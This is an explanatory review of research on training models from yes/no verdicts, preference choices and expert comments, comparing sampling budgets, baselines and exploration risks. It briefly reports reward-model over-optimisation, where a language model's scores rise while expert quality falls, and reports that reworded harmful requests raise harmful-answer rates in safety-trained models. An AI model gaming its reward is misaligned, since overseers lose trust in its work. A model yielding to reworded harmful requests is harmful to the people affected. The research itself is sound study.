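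The Banditron chooses its own guesses, but many companies have only a log of an older system's answers and users' responses. Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, tested whether a deep network could learn from such a log. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and simulated an older system that was wrong about 49% of the time. They then trained a ResNet-20 network on that system's guesses, the probability of each guess and whether each guess was correct.

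The network's test error fell from 13% to 8.2% as the log grew from about 50,000 verdicts to about 250,000. By then it matched the error of the same network trained on all 50,000 labels. Joachims and colleagues don't say exactly how many verdicts this took, but it was at most about five per label.

This requires far less feedback than on ImageNet, mainly because the older system was right half the time. A log of 250,000 verdicts covers each of the 50,000 images about five times. If the system was about equally accurate on all the images, more than nine in ten would have at least one "yes", so the log would contain nearly the whole labelled dataset.

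Joachims and colleagues gave each wrong guess in the log a loss of 1 and each right guess 0, and used importance weights to correct for the older system's preferences. With these losses alone, the network did worse than the older system that had produced the log. It could reduce its measured loss by moving probability away from the logged guess for an image and towards categories that the older system hadn't tried on that image.

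Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every loss fixed this. Values between 0.8 and 1.0 worked well. With 0.9, a right guess counts as −0.9 and a wrong one as 0.1, so the network learns mainly from successes. A common choice of baseline, the average loss of the network being trained, would have been around 0.1, well below the range that worked. When the log is fixed, a constant baseline affects the noise and can also change what the network learns, because a flexible network can fit chance patterns in the older system's guesses.

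### One verdict per message

Starting from a pretrained language model makes the disadvantage of learning from verdicts much smaller still. Yuan (2026), in *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, used versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models read a message and a list of options and give each option a probability, without writing any text. Yuan first trained them with labels on other tasks, then tested them on Banking77, a set of customer messages to a bank, with ten possible topics for each message. Yuan tested only the smaller model on a second set of messages, labelled by emotion.

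For each message, the starting model sampled one option, with a small share of random guesses, and received a yes/no verdict on it. Yuan's method, CAPS, then trained the model to reduce the squared difference between the probability it gave that option and the verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no). The table compares the accuracy after 5,000 messages with that of models trained on every label or only on the answers that received a "yes".

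| Task and model size | Before training | "Yes" answers only | All verdicts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, 0.6 billion | 85.1% | 90.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Banking77, 1.7 billion | 84.8% | 91.3% | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Emotion, 0.6 billion | 54.0% | 61.5% | 82.7% | 87.1% |

One verdict per message gave 84% to 94% of the improvement from one label per message. The loss is small because the smaller model's sampled answers on Banking77 were right 74% of the time. But a "yes" mostly reinforces answers the model was already likely to give. On the emotion task, where the model initially made many more mistakes, training only on the "yes" answers gave less than a quarter of the improvement from labels.

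The "no" verdicts also made the smaller model's confidence more reliable. Suppose a bank acts automatically on answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 95%. After training on "yes" answers alone, the model reached that threshold on 91.6% of the Banking77 messages, and 94.2% of those answers were correct. After training on all verdicts, it reached the threshold on 74.3% of the messages, and 98.6% of those answers were correct.

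Part of the Banking77 result may be specific to that task. One of the ten options was always "other", which was never right, and 27% of the "no" verdicts were about it. A model could improve just by learning to avoid that option. The emotion task had no such option, and "no" verdicts helped more there, although Yuan trained the comparison model only once on each task.

Yuan also flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of the verdicts at random, which lowered accuracy by 0.6, 2.2 and 4.1 points, with one run at each rate. Training in these runs stopped early, at a point chosen using a held-out part of the log. When training continued to the end with 30% flipped, the model memorised the false verdicts and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, worse than before training.

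In another experiment, Yuan used REINFORCE with a reward of one minus the squared difference between the sampled option's probability and the verdict (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). In the four-option example, where B is correct and the probabilities are 50%, 10%, 30% and 10%, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.75, 0.19, 0.91 and 0.99. The correct answer receives the lowest reward because its probability is far from 1, while the wrong answers' probabilities are closer to 0. In one run, accuracy on questions asking for a sentiment rating fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. REINFORCE with ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 avoided this collapse. CAPS uses the same squared difference but differentiates it through the probability, so a "yes" always raises the sampled option's probability.

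*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) reports that when a language model writes out its answers and trains with GRPO on a small set of options, all the answers in a group often choose the same category, so the group gives no gradient. *GTA* (2025) trains the model on labels as well as verdicts. The model first writes a quick guess, which it learns from labels, and then some reasoning and a final answer, which it learns through reinforcement learning. On four text-classification benchmarks, this gave better results than either method alone and converged much faster than pure reinforcement learning.

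### Starting points and single right answers

How many verdicts it takes to match one label in these experiments depends heavily on how often the model guesses right at the start. An untrained ImageNet classifier needs hundreds of guesses to find one correct label, whereas Yuan's models learned nearly as much from 5,000 verdicts as from 5,000 labels. Most of these experiments start from untrained models, which is close to the worst case for verdicts. Their ratios of verdicts to labels therefore don't apply to a pretrained language model as a whole, though they can still apply to individual questions that it almost always gets wrong.

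These experiments also count only one answer to each question as right. This is the best case for labels, but it can make the simulated verdicts stricter than a person's. Erez and colleagues note that an image can have several correct labels, perhaps as many as ten. If ten of 1,000 categories suited a photograph, a person would accept one random guess in 100, while a program checking against a single stored label would accept one in 1,000. Kakade and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the Reuters stories that didn't have exactly one of the four labels, about 16% of the total.

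*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies questions with several right answers. It proves that, when the list of possible answers is finite, a learner given yes/no verdicts can learn the same problems as one shown every right answer to each training question. The guarantee needs more examples as the list gets longer. But people who write demonstrations usually supply one good answer, and none of these experiments compares verdicts with that kind of label.

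A fixed list of answers also makes it easier for a learner to get started. A classifier guessing evenly among 1,000 categories has a 95% chance of finding the right one within 3,000 guesses. A language model writing a proof has no such list and may never produce a correct proof.

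## Experiments on language models

A pretrained language model starts from a much better position than an untrained classifier. Before Koyluoglu trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B on any verdicts, 37.5% of its sampled answers to held-out competition-style mathematics problems were right. At that pass rate, a verdict carries 0.95 bits of information on average, compared with about 0.01 bits for a verdict on an untrained ImageNet classifier's guess.

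The model's success rate varied widely between questions. It failed all eight attempts at 34.3% of the training problems and succeeded in all eight at 17.1%, so the results depend heavily on which questions the trainers choose and how many answers they sample for each. In most of these experiments a program judges the answers, so generating them takes the most computation, and researchers study how best to use a fixed number of answers.

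### One answer or eight per question

Suppose a training step has a budget of $B$ answers and the trainers sample $m$ of them for each question, so that the step covers $B/m$ questions. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that the variance of the gradient estimate is then

$$\frac{W + mV}{B}$$

where $W$ is the variance among answers to the same question and $V$ is the variance between the average gradients of different questions. The first part depends only on the total number of answers. The second grows with $m$, because a step that covers fewer questions averages out less of the difference between them. If $V$ is a tenth of $W$, moving from one answer per question to eight raises the variance from $1.1W/B$ to $1.8W/B$, an increase of 64%.

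The formula assumes that every question already has a baseline. Choi and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, with a fixed baseline for each question. (They describe the baselines as averages over eight separately generated answers in the main text, but as pass rates supplied with the dataset in the appendix.) They compared one answer to each of $B$ questions with eight answers to each of $B/8$ questions. The gradient was noisier with eight answers per question at each of the 20 training steps, and the gap was wider when the questions came from several subjects instead of mathematics alone.

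This is evidence about noise, not accuracy, and the researchers only approximated the noise from the running averages that the optimiser keeps. The budget also leaves out the answers used to compute the baselines. If each baseline takes eight answers, the "one answer" method uses nine the first time it is applied to a question.

Trainers without ready-made baselines must estimate them. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) samples one answer per question and subtracts a running estimate of that question's pass rate from the reward. Choi and colleagues object that there are no earlier results to base this estimate on when the model hasn't seen the question before. Trainers must then either sample many answers in advance or go through the data several times, which is impractical with a very large collection.

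*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper, *It Takes Two*, in which GRPO with two answers per question matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. The guide's explanation is that GRPO works mainly by contrasting better answers with worse ones, which a pair already does, and that an accurate baseline matters less. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) partly supports this. With two, four or eight answers to each GSM8K problem, the update moved the parameters along only about two directions. Larger groups still learned faster because they gave a better estimate of the direction from wrong answers to right ones.

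Choi and colleagues also compared accuracy, giving each method the same amount of computation and training on 92,000 questions from six subjects. With Qwen3-4B, pairs with a leave-one-out baseline averaged 56.4% over 17 benchmarks, and DAPO with groups of eight averaged 56.8%. With a different OLMo model, the figures were 48.3% and 48.0%. So a pair with a very rough baseline did about as well as a group of eight, although DAPO differs in other ways, such as discarding groups whose verdicts all agree and generating replacements.

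Their own method, POISE, also samples pairs but predicts each answer's baseline from the model's internal activations recorded while it wrote the other answer. It averaged 58.1% and 49.9%. POISE uses the other answer because a baseline that depends on the answer being scored biases the gradient. This bias lowered accuracy in a smaller test on mathematics with one answer per question. Qwen3-4B reached 47.5% when the baseline was predicted from the question alone, but only 40.7% when the prediction also used activations from the answer being scored.

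### Ten ways to divide a step

Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 steps with ten combinations of questions and answers per question, tuning the learning rate for each and running every setting twice. One set of runs drew questions at random. The other used a curriculum that sorts questions into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. The curriculum keeps a running estimate of how mixed the verdicts in each bin are and mostly draws from the bins where they are most mixed. It occasionally returns to the other bins in case the model has improved.

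The table shows accuracy on 500 held-out problems for the four combinations that use 128 answers per step.

| Questions × answers | Random groups with no update | Accuracy, random questions | Accuracy, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 62% | 40.87% | **42.94%** |
| 16 × 8 | 48% | 41.43% | 42.30% |
| 8 × 16 | 37% | 41.45% | 42.25% |
| 4 × 32 | 31% | **41.59%** | 42.53% |

With random questions, accuracy was highest at four questions per step, and this held at 32 and 64 answers per step. Random sampling can only limit the answers wasted on questions that are too easy or too hard by using a large group of answers for each question. The curriculum avoids most of those questions, so it can use small groups, and it did best with many questions per step.

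The differences within each column are small. Koyluoglu puts the curriculum's average gain over the ten combinations at 0.64 points, or 2.5 standard errors. This implies a standard error of roughly 0.8 points for a single combination. The pattern across budgets is more convincing than any one comparison.

It is also unclear why the curriculum helps. Across the ten combinations, its gain in accuracy had no correlation with the share of wasted groups it removed, though wasting fewer groups is the obvious explanation. The gain did correlate with the variety of difficulty within a step, at 0.88, but when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy rose by much less than expected from the correlation.

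### Larger groups for longer training

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive experiments, which used about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours and tried groups of 8 to 2,048 answers. The researchers trained the main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 6,000 easy problems, with initial pass rates between 30% and 60%, and 5,000 hard ones, with rates of at most 6.25%.

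They first fixed the number of questions per step at 32 and varied the group size, so that larger groups meant fewer steps for the same total number of answers. Small groups improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger groups improved more slowly at first but kept improving for longer. The best group size therefore rose with the total number of answers, up to about 512 on the easy problems, and groups of 1,024 or 2,048 did no better.

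*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found a similar pattern in 7-billion-parameter models trained with groups of 4 to 32 sampled answers. Models trained with groups of 32 always learned the most per question, but when little computation was available, models trained with smaller groups learned more for the same amount of computation.

On the hard set, the best group size levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 ended with lower accuracy than smaller ones, even though right answers are rare there and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Cheng and colleagues explain that with large groups, most answers go to problems the model never solves, whereas small groups allow more updates on the problems it sometimes solves. Larger groups did help the model solve hard problems at least once in four attempts.

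When the number of answers per step was fixed instead, sampling more answers to fewer questions worked better on the easy set as training went on. This seems to contradict the formula that favours one answer per question. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit of large groups of answers per question to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem hurts another. Even on the easy set, the model's success rate on some problems fell from at least 30% to nearly zero. For the same total number of answers, this happened to fewer problems with groups of 128 than with groups of eight.

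### Skipping questions before paying for them

*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different way to divide the budget. Its method, Pilot-Commit, first samples a few answers to each of 384 questions as a pilot. It then skips questions with a success rate below 12.5% or above 75%, and samples more answers for only 128 of the rest. If each of these questions gets 64 answers in total, for example, 16 come from the pilot and 48 from the second stage.

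The table shows how many answers, in millions, each method generated before it first reached a target accuracy on a set of mathematics benchmarks. GRPO here is the ordinary version, which generates the same number of answers for every question.

| Model size | Answers per question | Target | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 44.0% | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
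| 4 billion | 64 | 47.3% | 1.66 | 2.50 | not reached |
| 8 billion | 64 | 47.3% | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| 14 billion | 64 | 57.0% | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |
| 1.5 billion | 16 | 41.3% | 1.93 | 1.97 | 4.49 |
| 4 billion | 16 | 45.0% | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.69 |
| 8 billion | 16 | 47.1% | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 14 billion | 16 | 54.3% | 0.51 | 0.52 | not reached |

With large groups, Pilot-Commit used a third to almost a half fewer answers than GRPO, but the saving ranged from almost nothing to 30% with 16 answers per question. Half of those 16 answers go to the pilot, so skipping a question saves only eight.

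Pilot-Commit also saves time. On the 14-billion-parameter model, each step took 299 seconds, against 248 for GRPO, but with 64 answers per question Pilot-Commit reached the target in about 175 steps instead of 500, or roughly 15 hours instead of 34. GRPO learned more per question, because Pilot-Commit uses up many questions that it then skips. Someone with few questions and plenty of computing power therefore has less reason to use Pilot-Commit.

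The table also compares group sizes. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO needed 0.63 million answers to reach 47.1% in groups of 16, and 1.56 million to reach 47.3% in groups of 64. With the other three models, the large groups reached targets 2.3 to 2.7 points higher. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that small groups learn faster but large groups eventually score higher.

### Baselines, learning rates and the disagreement over group size

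Differences in baselines explain much of the disagreement. The noise formula gives each question a baseline without extra samples, so there is little reason to sample the same question twice. GRPO has to compute its baseline from the group, and a group whose verdicts all agree provides no learning signal. The curriculum worked better with many questions and small groups, which fits this explanation because it had already removed most of the uninformative groups.

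Learning rates can't be the whole explanation, because Koyluoglu tuned them separately and random sampling still did better with large groups. But a comparison that doesn't tune them can be misleading. With four questions and four answers per step, random sampling reached 40.95% at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 36.89% at twice that rate, which is worse than before training. That four-point gap is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the ten combinations when each used its best learning rate.

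Most of the other studies tuned the learning rate less thoroughly. Kim and colleagues used one rate for all their runs, even though selecting questions with mixed verdicts makes the updates larger. In Koyluoglu's runs, the selected groups contributed 1.7 to 2.0 times as much to each update as random ones. Cheng and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the number of answers per step, which gives a group of 512 a rate eight times that of a group of eight. This rule gives the same rate however 64 answers are divided into groups, but the best rates Koyluoglu found for random sampling at 64 answers per step differed by a factor of eight. Some of that difference is probably chance, since there were only two runs per setting.

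The experiments also differ in size. A 250-step run by Koyluoglu used at most 32,000 answers, about half the number that Cheng and colleagues allowed in a single step. With 32,000 answers, a model rarely trains on the same question twice, so interference and overfitting over many passes have little time to develop. Cheng and colleagues found that overfitting also changes the best group size. With only 500 training problems, groups of 256 did best, and groups of 512 made the model worse on new problems.

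### MaxRL on mazes and mathematics

Sampling more answers can also change what training maximises. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compared MaxRL, which divides by the number of right answers in a group, with GRPO and the leave-one-out estimator.

In the maze experiment, a small model of about 3 million parameters learned to find its way through a million 17-by-17 mazes. The researchers first gave it a short period of supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed. They then trained it for 9,000 steps of 256 mazes each, with 4 to 128 answers per maze, or between 9 million and 295 million answers in all.

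MaxRL with four answers per maze did better than the leave-one-out estimator with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. These gaps are surprisingly large because, with four answers, MaxRL's objective contains only three terms of the log-likelihood series, so a maze the model solves 1% of the time gets just 1.7 times the weight of one it solves half the time. A loss of variety may partly explain the gaps. Models trained with the other two methods solved hardly any more mazes in many attempts than in one, which left them few new successes to learn from. The researchers also kept the other settings the same as they changed the number of answers, although Koyluoglu's results suggest that the best learning rate would have changed too.

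On GSM8K, where the set of problems is fixed, MaxRL improved more slowly at first but ended with higher accuracy than the other two methods. The researchers trained SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, for up to 50 passes through the data, with 128 answers per problem in each pass. The other two methods reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes (1,280 answers per problem), when they were still ahead of MaxRL. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 passes (3,840 answers per problem).

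The largest test used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 answers per problem. Each run sampled 4.1 million answers over 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's single-answer accuracy matched or exceeded GRPO's. The difference was greater when a perfect checker could pick a right answer out of many attempts. In that setting, models trained with MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than those trained with GRPO for the same chance of success, though this doesn't mean that training took fewer verdicts.

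In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL also raised the chance of at least one success in many attempts above that of the untrained model. GRPO tended to lower this chance when the number of attempts was large. Koyluoglu's GRPO runs mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. The curriculum raised the share of problems the model solved in all 16 attempts from 12.8% to 15.1%, but the share it solved at least once rose only from 73.4% to 75.0%.

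### Verdicts and worked solutions

These experiments compare different ways of using yes/no verdicts. The result of a comparison with supervised learning, which needs worked solutions here, depends heavily on what the researchers hold equal.

Verdicts have the advantage over demonstrations when both methods use the same number of questions. In the one-problem experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model learned from more than a million of its own answers, whereas a supervised learner with one worked solution would have a single text to imitate. If the methods are instead given equal amounts of the teacher's time, demonstrations do better, at least when the teacher is a person. Based on GDPval, an expert can give 3.7 verdicts in the time it takes to write one demonstration. At that rate, the 32,000 verdicts in Koyluoglu's largest 250-step runs would take experts as long as writing 8,600 worked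 solutions, and those runs raised the model's accuracy by about five points at best. The 4.1 million answers that GRPO needed with the 14-billion-parameter model would correspond to 1.1 million worked solutions.

Trainers can also fine-tune a model on its own correct answers. The model imitates complete solutions, as in supervised learning, but the trainers need verdicts to find the correct ones. If they sample new answers at every step, this is rejection sampling, and the update is MaxRL's without the extra subtraction. The methods differ more when trainers collect the answers once and train on them for many steps, because the model changes while the answers stay the same. Sampling more answers per question eventually stops helping here too. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed set of questions limited this kind of fine-tuning, however many answers the researchers sampled.

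Training on yes/no verdicts often follows training on demonstrations, as it did in the maze experiment. The verdicts can then improve the model on questions for which nobody has written a solution.

### When people supply the verdicts

People cannot give the millions of verdicts that some training runs use, so a learned rater usually gives them instead. Christiano suggested this kind of rater, which is now called a reward model.

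In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) studied how to collect the judgements for such a model. They trained a Gemma language model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 questions. For each question, a judge chose the better of two answers. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, as does a yes/no verdict on a single answer.

The standard approach, offline training, collects all the judge's choices between answers from the original model, fits a reward model to them and then trains the language model. The online version updates both models after every 64 choices, so the judge always compares answers from a recent version of the language model. The most efficient method also chose which answers to compare. It sampled 16 answers to each question, had 100 small networks predict the judge's choice for every pair, and sent the judge the pair on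 which the predictions varied most. For example, when a question asked only whether a comment was positive or negative, it selected "positive" and "neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched the performance of offline training on 200,000, measured by how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The tenfold reduction is in the number of choices, not in computation, since the online methods generated 32 answers for every choice the judge made.

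Asghari and colleagues simulated the choices instead of collecting them from people. They used a reward model built from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and they used the same model to measure the final results. Real people may be less consistent, and their judgements may be harder to predict from a few thousand examples.

The paper also projects a much larger, thousandfold gain. The researchers fitted a simple curve to each method's results and extended both curves until a million choices with the new method matched a billion with offline training. No run used more than 200,000 choices, so the projection goes at least five times beyond the data for the new method and 5,000 times beyond it for offline training. A slight error in the shape of either curve would greatly change the projected gain.

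During online training, performance also collapsed after a certain number of batches unless the researchers added a small positive number to every reward, which they call an affirmative nudge. Adding a constant doesn't change the average REINFORCE step when the answers are an ordinary sample from the model. Here, however, the method trained partly on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, and it drew every word fragment from the model's five most probable options. Those limits also kept its exploration to answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

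### Scores and written comments

A person who judges an answer can usually say more about it than "yes" or "no". Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much this extra feedback helps when experts can assess only a small number of answers. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote an assessment of each piece of work and gave it a score.

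Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans, but required on the order of 100,000 assessments. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured what fraction of them other methods recovered with fewer assessments. Those methods used a copy of the model being trained as the reward model and trained it to grade using the expert's assessments.

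The danger is over-optimisation, where the reward model's scores for the language model's work rise while the expert's opinion of it falls. To counter this, the researchers periodically collected new assessments of the latest work and updated the reward model. For the stories, fine-tuning the reward model on complete assessments recovered the whole gain with a third of the expert's effort, and about 80% of it with a twentieth. For the research plans, a tenth of the effort recovered the whole gain.

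Reward models trained on scores alone did much worse than those trained on both scores and comments. Ye and Benton trained one on only the scores for the stories, using the same number of assessments as before, 20,000 at the start and 10,000 more in each round. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round, whereas the reward model trained on complete assessments could be used for 800 steps between updates. In a smaller experiment, training on only the comments worked as well as using both.

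The comments probably account for much of the difference, but the reward model trained on scores also produced a number directly, while the other wrote out its reasoning before grading, which may have made it harder to exploit. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and compared scores with comments only on the stories. They also counted assessments, not the time each one takes. A human expert needs longer to write a comment than to give a score, though for a long piece of work most of the time may go on reading it.

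Adding the expert's comments to the reward model's instructions, without any fine-tuning, required the fewest resources but had limited success. It recovered up to 35% of the gain on the stories with a fiftieth of the assessments. It also recovered about 35% on the research plans, but Haiku 4.5 had already recovered 39% there by grading its own work with the expert's original instructions. That method used the expert's assessments only to decide when to stop.

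## Why learning needs rare answers, and what it costs to sample them

With binary feedback, somebody has to receive the answers that the verdicts are about. The argument that this is a special cost of the method has four premises:

1. A verdict exists only for an answer the model has produced.
2. A good answer with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ tries on average to find. A bad answer with probability $q$ takes $1/q$ tries on average before anyone can mark it down directly.
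3. A label needs no such tries. It lowers the logit of every wrong answer, including answers the model has never given.
4. If the answers go to users, the tries happen to people.

So a deployed model that learns from verdicts must sometimes give people answers it considers unlikely, and some of these may do harm.

The wait can be much longer than average, since a 95% chance of seeing the good answer requires about $3/p$ tries. Long answers also tend to have a small $p$. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that the chance of sampling a correct solution shrinks exponentially with the length of the reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error in 37% of attempts, but 1,000 steps in only one attempt in 23,000.

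### How often users meet a rare answer

If a model gives $N$ answers and each has an independent probability $q$ of doing harm, the expected number of harms is $Nq$. The chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq}$$

The table shows the results for 10 million answers.

| Probability of harm per answer | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.1 | 9.5% |
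| $10^{-7}$ | 1 | 63% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 10 | 99.995% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 100 | almost 100% |

Ten million answers is not many for a popular product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. If one answer in a million causes harm, a billion answers would cause harm about 1,000 times.

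Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such answers in advance. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a behaviour with probability $q$ is absent from $m$ tests but appears at least once in $N$ uses:

$$(1-q)^m\left[1-(1-q)^N\right]$$

For $q = 10^{-6}$ and 10 million uses, this chance is 99% after 10,000 tests and still 37% after a million.

### How exploration changes the odds

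These figures assume that the model samples according to its own probabilities. To find good answers sooner, trainers often make it explore, that is, give answers other than its current most likely one. With language models, they usually do this by adjusting the temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. If one option is $R$ times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is $R^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$. An option a million times less likely than the leading one at temperature 1 is only 10,000 times less likely at temperature 1.5 and 1,000 times less likely at temperature 2, but a trillion times less likely at temperature 0.5.

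A simpler method, epsilon-greedy, replaces a small share of answers with random ones, as the Banditron does. The table shows both ideas applied to a question with 1,000 options. The leading option is acceptable and has almost all the probability. One option is better, with a probability of one in 1,000, and another is harmful, with a probability of one in a million. The rest have negligible probabilities unless the model picks at random. The last row shows ordinary sampling with 1% random picks mixed in.

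| Sampling | Better option | Harmful option | Harms in 10 million answers | Harms per better answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 3% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 1% random picks | 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 110 | 0.011 |

Sampling at temperature 2 finds the better option about 30 times as often but does 1,000 times as much harm, so there are about 30 times as many harms per discovery. Harms per discovery rise whenever the harmful option is less likely than the useful one, because raising the temperature favours the less likely of the two. Random picks are a worse trade-off here, since they multiply the harm by 11 without finding the better option noticeably more often. They also don't depend on the probability the model gives an option, so even a one-in-a-trillion option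 comes up in at least one in 100,000 answers on average.

With a large vocabulary, high temperatures also ruin the text. Suppose one token is the most likely and 99,999 others are each a million times less likely. The most likely token has a probability of 91% at temperature 1, 9% at temperature 1.5 and 1% at temperature 2. At both higher temperatures, most of the output is noise, yet each unlikely token is only about ten times as likely as at temperature 1, because so many of them share the probability.

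A model must produce a harmful answer once before feedback can mark it down directly, however rare the answer is. Exploration only makes that happen sooner. If users would receive the harmful answer ten times anyway, marking it down early might prevent some of the other nine. But if its probability is $10^{-12}$ at temperature 1, the chance that it appears in 10 million answers is only one in 100,000. At temperature 2 its probability is about $10^{-6}$, so it would appear about ten times in the same number of answers. Without exploration, the users who received it would almost certainly have escaped the harm.

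### Bad answers that nobody samples

Training can make a bad answer less likely even when that answer isn't sampled. Suppose a model gives the right option 99% of the time, an ordinary mistake almost 1% of the time and a dangerous option once in a million. Training on one label with a step of size 1 lowers the probability of the dangerous option by about 1%. That option's own logit falls by only a millionth, so nearly all of the drop comes from the right option, which gains probability and leaves less for all the others.

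A "yes" to the right option has the same effect as a label, and the model gets one 99% of the time. So here verdicts suppress the dangerous option almost as fast as labels would, usually without any user seeing it. A "no" to the dangerous option, with a reward of −1, lowers its probability by 86% in one step, but the model gives a million answers on average before it gets one. About 2,600 labels on the same question, or slightly more verdicts, achieve the same reduction.

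This indirect route depends on having a right answer that can take probability from all the others. If a question has many good answers, a "yes" to one of them takes probability from the other good answers as well as from the dangerous one. With rewards of 1 and 0, a dangerous answer gets the same 0 as a harmless mistake, so the reward doesn't make training suppress it more strongly.

In a neural network, shared parameters spread the effects of each update further. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, trained a language model with GRPO on logic puzzles. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 25% changed the probabilities of tokens above 75% more than updating those likely tokens directly. Training therefore alters outputs that received no verdict, but not always for the better. When they updated all tokens, slightly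 fewer than half of the likely tokens in successful answers became more probable.

Safety training also generalises unevenly. It can suppress a harmful answer to one wording of a request but leave it quite likely when somebody asks the same thing differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models that would answer them. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

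### Which rare tokens are worth keeping

Most rare outputs are neither exceptionally good nor dangerous. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined the unlikely tokens that models sampled while solving mathematics problems. Some, such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", can start a new line of reasoning. Others, such as "cost" and "fine", were irrelevant to the problem. The useful words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones throughout training.

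With GRPO, the model gradually stopped writing the useful words where they were unlikely, and "wait" remained mainly where the model was already sure to write it. Huang and colleagues' method, Lp-Reg, protects an unlikely token in an unsuccessful answer if its probability is at least 2% of the most likely token's. The entropy bonus, a standard alternative, rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely over all tokens. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

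| Model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | Lp-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 48.6% | 23.3% | 52.5% |

These are each run's best scores, so they overstate how well every method performs, but the failure of the entropy bonus is too large for that to explain. Removing the 2% threshold made Lp-Reg protect the noise too, and training collapsed. So, at least in mathematics, useful exploration doesn't seem to require the extreme tail of the distribution.

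Avoiding very unlikely tokens is not enough to make a model's exploration safe, because a rare answer can consist of fairly ordinary tokens. Four choices with probabilities of 3% each lead to an answer with a probability of about one in a million, even though each choice would pass a 2% threshold.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that REINFORCE barely updates unlikely answers, while Yang and colleagues find that unlikely tokens dominate the updates. These can both be true because a token's average effect depends on how often the model samples it as well as on the size of each update. Yang and colleagues prove that when the model samples a token with probability $\pi$, the gradient's size is roughly proportional to $1-\pi$. The model samples that token only a fraction $\pi$ of the time, so the average contribution is roughly proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$. A token with a probability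 of 0.1% therefore has almost no effect on average, but causes a large update on the rare occasions when the model samples it.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured this imbalance in a batch of updates. Tokens with probabilities below 20% produced a gradient about four times as long as the full gradient, and tokens above 80% produced one half as long as the full gradient. One group's gradient can be longer than the total because the other tokens partly cancel it. Yang and colleagues reduced the weight of unlikely tokens and also tried updating them separately from the likely ones. Together, the two changes improved a small model's results on the logic puzzles by 46% over ordinary GRPO. Reducing the weight is compatible with protecting useful rare words, because it also softens the penalty when such a word appears in a failed answer.

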